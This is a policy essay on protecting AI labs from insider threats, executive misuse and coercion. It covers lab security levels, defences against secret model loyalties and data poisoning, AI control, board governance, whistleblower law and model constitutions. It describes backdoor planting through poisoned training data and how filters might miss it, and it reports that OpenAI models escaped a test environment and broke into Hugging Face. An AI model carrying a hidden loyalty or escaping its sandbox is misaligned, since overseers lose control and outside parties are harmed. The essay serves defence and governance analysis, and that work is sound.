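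Tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them, work more slowly. RAND's level 2 calls for records that staff can't edit, and at level 4 these go over a one-way connection to a separate network, so that nobody can go back and change an entry. The Linwei Ding case showed that such records are of little use until someone connects them. RAND recommends that the system raise an alert about any activity outside a short list that the security team understands.

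Telling staff about the monitoring also gives an employee under threat a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on her courage, because she can truthfully say that the lab would notice.

### Finding hidden changes to a model

An insider who alters a model may do more damage than one who steals it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else. They regard a sophisticated secret loyalty as the most severe long-term danger and propose four lines of defence.

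The first step would be to secure the systems used for training. A lab can regularly compare the hash of the model it is running with the hash of the model it approved. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, so this check would reveal that someone had swapped the weights, but not that the approved version already had a loyalty in it. The check is also hard to use during training, because the weights change at every step.

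One remedy is to save the model's weights at each training step, together with the data and settings that produced them, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that storage would become a bottleneck. A one-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps would need 100,000 terabytes for the weights alone. They think training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly are a promising alternative, but say this approach needs more research.

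For training data, Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change, and a record of where each item came from and what the lab did to it. A lab can also plant known bad samples to test whether its filters still catch them. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among teams, so that no single insider understands them all. But they acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who see the whole system. That makes it a poor choice if one of those few people is the threat.

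The second defence is to search the training data for poisoned examples. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne apply that result to a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They calculate that if poison made up about 0.0003% of the data, a filter that caught 99.9% of it would still let through enough to plant a backdoor. The calculation extrapolates to a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment, and a simple trigger is easier to plant than a loyalty. Still, it suggests that filtering alone is not enough. Insiders are a particular worry in the later stages of training, because much of the data used then is private and labs probably check it less carefully.

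The third defence is auditing the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne, like Forethought, think that questioning a model isn't enough, and they want auditors to examine its weights at every stage of development. That requires giving more people access to the weights, which makes theft harder to prevent.

The last defence, called AI control, is meant to limit the harm from anything the audits may have missed. Whoever uses the model limits what it can do, runs it in isolation and watches its behaviour. A customer can do this without the developer's help, so the developer's chief executive can't switch it off, though Banerjee and Aarne don't stress this advantage. They also endorse using one company's models to check another's.

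None of this is close to standard practice. Banerjee and Aarne call all four approaches "significantly underdeveloped" and say that lost productivity discourages companies from adopting many of the infrastructure measures. They want the US government to write voluntary standards and organise exercises in which experts try to compromise labs' systems, starting with one or two volunteers.

Publishing system prompts is much easier. xAI promised to publish its prompts after the "white genocide" episode, and Anthropic publishes those for its own Claude apps. Outsiders can then spot an instruction that favours the owner, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Banerjee and Aarne propose that standards cover attestation, a technical proof to the user that a particular model is running with a particular prompt. Attestation would not expose a bias trained into the weights.

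### Helping someone who is under threat

Extortion often begins with a minor violation. RAND describes how an adversary may persuade an employee to copy one apparently harmless file, then threaten to turn her in unless she continues. She needs to be able to report the threat that day without losing her job.

To deter insiders, RAND suggests telling staff that the lab will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence. That may discourage a thief, but it could also give a blackmailer more leverage over someone who has already made a mistake. A lab could keep the warning and promise leniency to anyone who reports a threat before the lab finds out. Some people might abuse the promise, but the lab would probably lose less to them than to an employee who kept quiet and went on copying files.

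Colleagues can also help by reporting worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of removing information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. Coworkers who take it for disloyalty may stay silent out of kindness. They might speak up sooner if the lab treated it first as a sign that someone could be in trouble.

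Internal reporting does not help if the threat comes from the top. At level 4, RAND recommends giving staff clear instructions for contacting someone outside the company, such as the FBI, when a senior official may be involved.

RAND places guards, counterintelligence support and other personal protection for executives and staff with sensitive access only at level 5. This seems inconsistent with its general method, which is to place a measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. RAND scores extortion as feasible for attackers at level 3, and notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives. Cost may explain the gap, since few companies could guard hundreds of researchers. Limits on access also give attackers less reason to threaten any one researcher. But some cheaper protection could start at much lower levels, such as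 help with removing home addresses from public websites and a safe place to stay after a threat.

### Would these controls slow research too much?

RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones, especially over measures that would hurt productivity. Some thought weights could never be secure unless a lab restricted access to a few dozen people at most. Others called such a restriction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Opinions on the most capable states were even further apart, ranging from the view that level 3 would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder such a state.

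RAND concedes that much existing software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights. Strict limits on that access could therefore obstruct researchers who might find a secret loyalty. RAND proposes an isolated network where researchers can work freely but can't carry devices in or out. This costs more and is hard to provide for many people.

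Approvers also make mistakes. If two approvers each wrongly block 5% of good proposals, and they err independently, together they block almost 10%. A lab only weeks ahead of its rivals will notice the delays if every experiment needs both approvals.

Security measures don't have to slow most research, which doesn't involve copying a frontier model's weights, changing the code that guards them, or editing the instructions that millions of users depend on. A lab could require two-person authorisation and delays only for those actions and leave ordinary experiments alone. The objection that security slows research is therefore strongest against the full set of measures at levels 4 and 5. It is a weak reason to let one person change a public chatbot's prompt without anyone else's approval.

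### What could a chief executive switch off?

Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that follow. RAND tries to counter this at level 4 by giving the security team a veto over decisions that weaken protection and by vetting investors who might apply improper pressure. But the veto offers little protection if the chief executive can quickly replace the head of security.

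| Measure | Could a chief executive switch it off? | What would make that harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and output | Yes, by ordering new permissions | Limits built into hardware, which staff would have to replace |
| Two-person authorisation | Yes, if he chooses the approvers or can change the rule | An approver he can't dismiss |
| Delay before approval | Yes, by declaring an emergency | Outside consent for exceptions |
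| Tamper-evident logs | He could stop new entries or ignore the alerts, but not quietly rewrite old ones | A copy held outside the company |
| Confidential computing | Partly: he could order staff to sign different code, or leave the next model unprotected | An outside check on which code the lab signs |
| Records of training data and changes | Yes, for a future training run | Customers who refuse models without complete records |
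| Published system prompts | Yes, though outsiders would see that publication had stopped | Attestation |
| Personal protection | Yes, by cutting the budget | A contract that guarantees it to staff |

Until a lab automates its security team, he would still need people to carry out most of these orders, and they could refuse.

A chief executive sometimes has good reason to suspend a security control, such as to stop an attack in progress. A lab could allow this but have the system automatically notify the board and an outside auditor each time. The executive could still suspend the control, but would have to explain the decision while there was still time to reverse it.

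## Which laws and governance rules protect a lab and its staff from coercion?

An automatic notice to the board restrains a chief executive only if the directors are willing and able to act on it. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body power over who sits on the board. Other rules try to restrain employers who punish whistleblowers, developers who use powerful models in private, the models themselves, and governments. Most of the people who wrote these rules were thinking of accidents, theft or weapons, so the rules deal poorly with a chief executive who misuses the company's own AI.

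### The OpenAI Foundation's control over OpenAI

When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control through special shares called Class N. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, those shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors. Delaware's attorney general secured similar commitments, according to Delaware News (2025).

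The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the arrangement as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

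Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. But halting a release does little to constrain an executive who uses a model only inside the company. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, which could cover internal use, but the contract that defines its approval rights is secret.

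Investors could try to override the Foundation by removing the directors it appoints, but this takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The Foundation began with 26% of the shares. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, investors need 66.7 ÷ 74, or about 90%, of the remaining votes. They would therefore need the support of Microsoft, which has about 27% of the shares. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

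Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N shares. But it would then have no ordinary votes to cast against a removal, and investors would need only two-thirds of all ordinary votes, instead of 90% of those the Foundation doesn't hold.

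The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Surrendering the shares is not listed separately, but it would almost certainly count as a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a change. The agreement gives him no veto, so to stop the change he would have to go to court and argue that the directors were breaking their duty to the charity.

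A more immediate weakness is that the Foundation is run mostly by the people it is supposed to supervise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, finds that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The other nine would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. The annual training they receive on their separate duties to the two organisations may help honest directors, but it won't stop a director who has been compromised.

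The Foundation may not know enough to intervene either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and found no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The coalition's September report checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments to the attorneys general. It confirmed compliance with five and could only presume it for eight more, because so little was public. The coalition is not neutral, and OpenAI had subpoenaed one of the report's signatories, Nathan Calvin. But OpenAI could settle most of these questions by publishing the contract and the committee's record.

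These powers are also similar to those of the board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The agreements with the attorneys general would not stop the staff and Microsoft from forcing the directors to back down again.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and the company's founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before offering shares to the public, explains how the voting works:

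| Who holds the shares | What they vote on |
|---|---|
| The Trust (Class T) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| The seven founders, through a company they own (Class F) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters |
| Public investors (Class A) | General matters, with one vote per share |
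| Mainly strategic business partners (Class N) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, any four of the seven control the share, so Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, could not outvote the other five.

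The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to convince the directors it elected that they should dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. That should be enough to remove a chief executive who misuses a model, provided the trustees find out and he obeys the dismissal.

The Trust's powers are less secure. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the new filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, Anthropic's rules now allow roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023. This would protect Anthropic from a trustee whom an outsider had bribed or threatened, but would do much less to protect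 the public from a chief executive whom everyone at the company admired.

Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share is gone, its board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a new owner has to wait years to replace the whole board, but the delay would also protect bad directors.

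The Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's rules, including the requirement for an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. This is legal, but it gives her a say in choosing directors who might have to judge her brother.

Both labs are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh other interests against shareholders' profits, which could help them resist a rich bidder. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have refused it. But under Delaware law, only shareholders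 with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue if the directors neglect the public benefit.

Meta and SpaceX lack even these checks. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, Musk controls most of them at SpaceX, and no independent trust appoints either company's directors.

### Three laws for whistleblowers

A board or trust will often need an employee to tell it about a problem before it can act. Three legal schemes, one of them still a proposal, would protect such an employee from retaliation.

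| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | A bill that senators introduced in May 2025 |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors, including former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
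| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with a serious danger |
| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | The company, public authorities and, in limited circumstances, the press | Congress, federal authorities and managers |
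| Remedy | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins | Compensation and interim relief under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 protects the fewest people, because it covers only employees whose job includes assessing catastrophic risk. An engineer who runs a lab's servers may be the first to see an executive copying model weights, but she would have to rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other legal violation to the authorities. That law would not protect her if what she saw was alarming but legal.

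SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is an even bigger obstacle. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the model does one of three things. The model must give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that helped its developer's chief executive seize power by closely following instructions might do none of these. The law in effect treats human control as the safeguard, which makes sense for accidents but not when the danger comes from the person in control.

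SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. Developers must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report. A safety researcher who thought the chief executive had ordered a hidden change to a model could use this channel. She would be protected if she reasonably believed that the change created a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, or that the company had misled the public about such risks.

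The European directive is much stronger on paper. If an employee is treated badly after making a report, the employer has to prove it acted for another reason. No contract can waive these rights. An employee may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. However, a researcher in San Francisco could use that channel and still be unable to enforce the directive against her American employer.

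The American bill would protect more than SB 53 does, because it covers former staff and dangers that no law yet forbids. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts or private arbitration clauses to take away these protections. But neither protects someone who speaks to a journalist, so SB 53 would have done little about OpenAI's old exit agreements, which mainly restricted what departing staff could tell the public.

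Most reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often employees have used any of these protections in 2026. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, American securities law also protects employees who report fraud on shareholders, and they can receive a share of the resulting fines. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to serve him, the most practical accusation might be that he had deceived investors about the product.

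### What must developers report about internal use?

Labs usually run a model privately for weeks or months before they release it. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could often be read to include internal use. They recommend that each lab set up an oversight board to decide who may use these internal models and for what.

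*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, examines three sets of rules that deal with internal use more directly. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have almost the same text. Both require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about insiders. Companies that sign it agree to protect against insider threats and to tell the AI Office what security measures they have and how they use a model internally.

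None of these rules sets a detailed standard. SB 53 and RAISE require a developer to follow its own plan but set no minimum for what the plan must contain, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. OpenAI may have responded to this incentive. Not For Private Gain says that in May 2026 the company published a weaker version of its main safety policy to comply with the Californian and European rules. The older policy applies to models in internal use, while the new one largely applies to released models. OpenAI still has both policies, but only a breach of the newer one exposes it to penalties under SB 53.

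Delaney and colleagues propose what a good report would contain. For insiders, it would examine three things:

- **Means:** how much more damage someone could do with the internal model than with public ones.
- **Motive:** how the company vets people in sensitive jobs, and how many it has flagged as a concern.
- **Opportunity:** how many people have each kind of access, what the company logs, and which actions need several people's approval.

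The recommendations, which go beyond what the law requires, would also have companies report whether staff learn to recognise coercion and whether anyone being targeted has a confidential way to ask for help. Companies would give regulators the details in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could use them as a guide.

The proposal defines insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access. In principle that includes a chief executive, but most of the evidence the proposal asks for would reveal little about one. Background checks on new staff don't apply to a founder, and a count of people with access to a model doesn't show who can change the access rules. A report could cover the chief executive better if it also listed every time an executive overrode a control, and if the security chief could send the report to the regulator without the chief executive's approval.

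Labs often keep "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual safety training, so that they can test its capabilities. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people can use these versions. This information would be especially useful because an executive who wanted a model that wouldn't refuse his requests could use one of them.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which adds outside audits to such rules. An auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised, and a chief executive will find it harder to deceive an auditor than a regulator who only reads the company's reports. But if the law requires the auditor to check the company's plan, and the plan doesn't mention misuse by executives, the auditor may have no reason to look for it.

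The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also calls for outside auditors and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls and a board committee. The parties include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A committee that received the auditor's findings directly would be a check on a chief executive. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an executive who planned serious misconduct could ignore it or withdraw his company first.

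These reporting and audit rules aren't aimed at chief executives, but they could catch one indirectly if he made the company lie in a required report or break its published plan. SB 53 fines the company up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a large lab. The bigger deterrent is that subordinates would have to write or tolerate the false report, and some of them could blow the whistle.

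### Can a model refuse its own developer?

Developers can also train a model not to help anyone seize power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how it wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with them, even at Anthropic's request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is also one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

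The constitution suggests judging legitimacy by three questions. Is someone gaining power by a fair process, such as an election, or by fraud and coercion? Will that power remain subject to courts, elections and a free press? Is the person acting openly? These are good questions, but they would be hard to answer if a plotter asked for help with thousands of small tasks, none of which revealed the plan.

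The document also says Claude should stop helping and become passive if someone steals its weights, an insider trains it without authority, or Anthropic's official decision-makers engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. For now, Anthropic also wants it to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic's reason is that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, and a false accusation by an AI could do serious harm. A model could therefore refuse to help a chief executive without anyone else finding out.

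OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses the subject less directly. In 2025 OpenAI added principles that its models should never assist with persecution or mass surveillance, and should not be used to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. The Model Spec also forbids models from pursuing goals of their own, including revenue for OpenAI, a rule that is relevant to hidden loyalties. OpenAI's clearest promise is in its 2018 Charter, where it committed to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The attorneys general required the company to keep publishing the Charter, but the Charter is not part of its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain argues that, for this reason, the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI isn't legally binding.

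One weakness of these texts is that the company writes them and can change them. A chief executive who wanted a model to break a rule could change the rule first, or leave it in place and train a private model without it. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream Claude models but not some specialised ones, and helpful-only versions lack much of the refusal training by design. Training is also imperfect, so a model may not follow a written rule.

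The texts still make a plot harder to carry out. If the main model refuses, the executive needs a different one, and someone has to build it, run it and keep it out of the records that auditors see. The published rule also gives an engineer a reason to object. If her employer has said publicly that Claude will refuse to help even Anthropic seize power, an order to remove that refusal looks suspicious.

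### Protection from governments

Courts have done the most so far to protect a lab from a government. Judge Lin suspended the government-wide ban on Anthropic's products 17 days after the company sued. The courts have protected Anthropic's civilian business much better than its military business, and they can't review a threat if the lab gives in to it. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's clause in February, no judge would have considered whether Hegseth was entitled to demand it.

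Procurement law gives a supplier little protection because the American government may end most contracts for its own convenience. Congress could strengthen the supply-chain laws by requiring officials to hold a hearing before an exclusion takes effect, except in an emergency, and to show that they considered cancelling the contract instead.

Congress could also make clear that openly training a model to refuse a task does not "manipulate" it. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, Anthropic's rule that Claude must not help anyone seize power could count as manipulation if it made Claude refuse a military order. The secretary would still have to find that this created a serious enough risk. But an official who wanted AI that would obey unlawful orders could use that reading to argue for excluding the suppliers most likely to refuse.

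Labs would be in a stronger position if they acted together. A joint refusal would lower *p* in the compliance rule, because a government that carried out its threat would have no leading supplier left.

American competition law limits how far labs can go in acting together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The Court treated this as an illegal boycott even though the lawyers were trying to change public policy. Labs could reply that they want limits on surveillance, not higher prices, and the Court has protected some political boycotts. But competitors take a serious legal risk if they agree on terms for selling to a customer. They may safely lobby Congress together and support one another in court. Each may also decide independently to keep the same limits, although the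 first to do so can't be sure the others will follow.

### Do these protections put labs beyond democratic control?

People who distrust AI companies might see many of these safeguards as a problem. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the general votes through a share with no claim on the profits. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, objects that this concentrates authority in a small group whose views on safety and acceptable use may shape the model for years. Customers and ordinary investors can do little to change this arrangement. The Pentagon made a related argument in its dispute with Anthropic.

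The objection is partly right. A defence secretary answers to a president whom voters can replace, while nobody outside the Trust elects a trustee. It would be strange to count every limit on a government's power over labs as a gain for freedom, especially if some labs become as powerful as their executives expect.

But none of the protections lets a lab disobey a valid law. Congress could ban a use of AI, require a licence to train large models or tax the labs heavily, and neither the Trust nor the Foundation could refuse to comply. The court rulings for Anthropic restrained officials who had gone beyond what Congress allowed or had punished a company for its speech. A government that has the votes for a policy can carry it out without illegal threats. This reply is weakened by the fact that labs and their investors also spend heavily on elections, so they influence the laws meant to control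 them.

Rules built into the models are harder to reconcile with democratic control than a trust that decides who runs the company. A model's refusal can stop a public official in the middle of a task, based on what the company decided in advance counts as legitimate. This protects the public when the official is attempting a coup, but it also means a private company can overrule an official who is carrying out a lawful, controversial policy.

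Letting officials write these rules would remove the protection in the cases where it matters most. A more modest remedy would be to copy OpenAI's agreement with California, which requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to weaken its control. Labs could give the same public notice before changing what their models will do for people seeking power, including versions only their staff can use. Legislators would then have time to object or pass a law, and no single official or executive could change the rule overnight.
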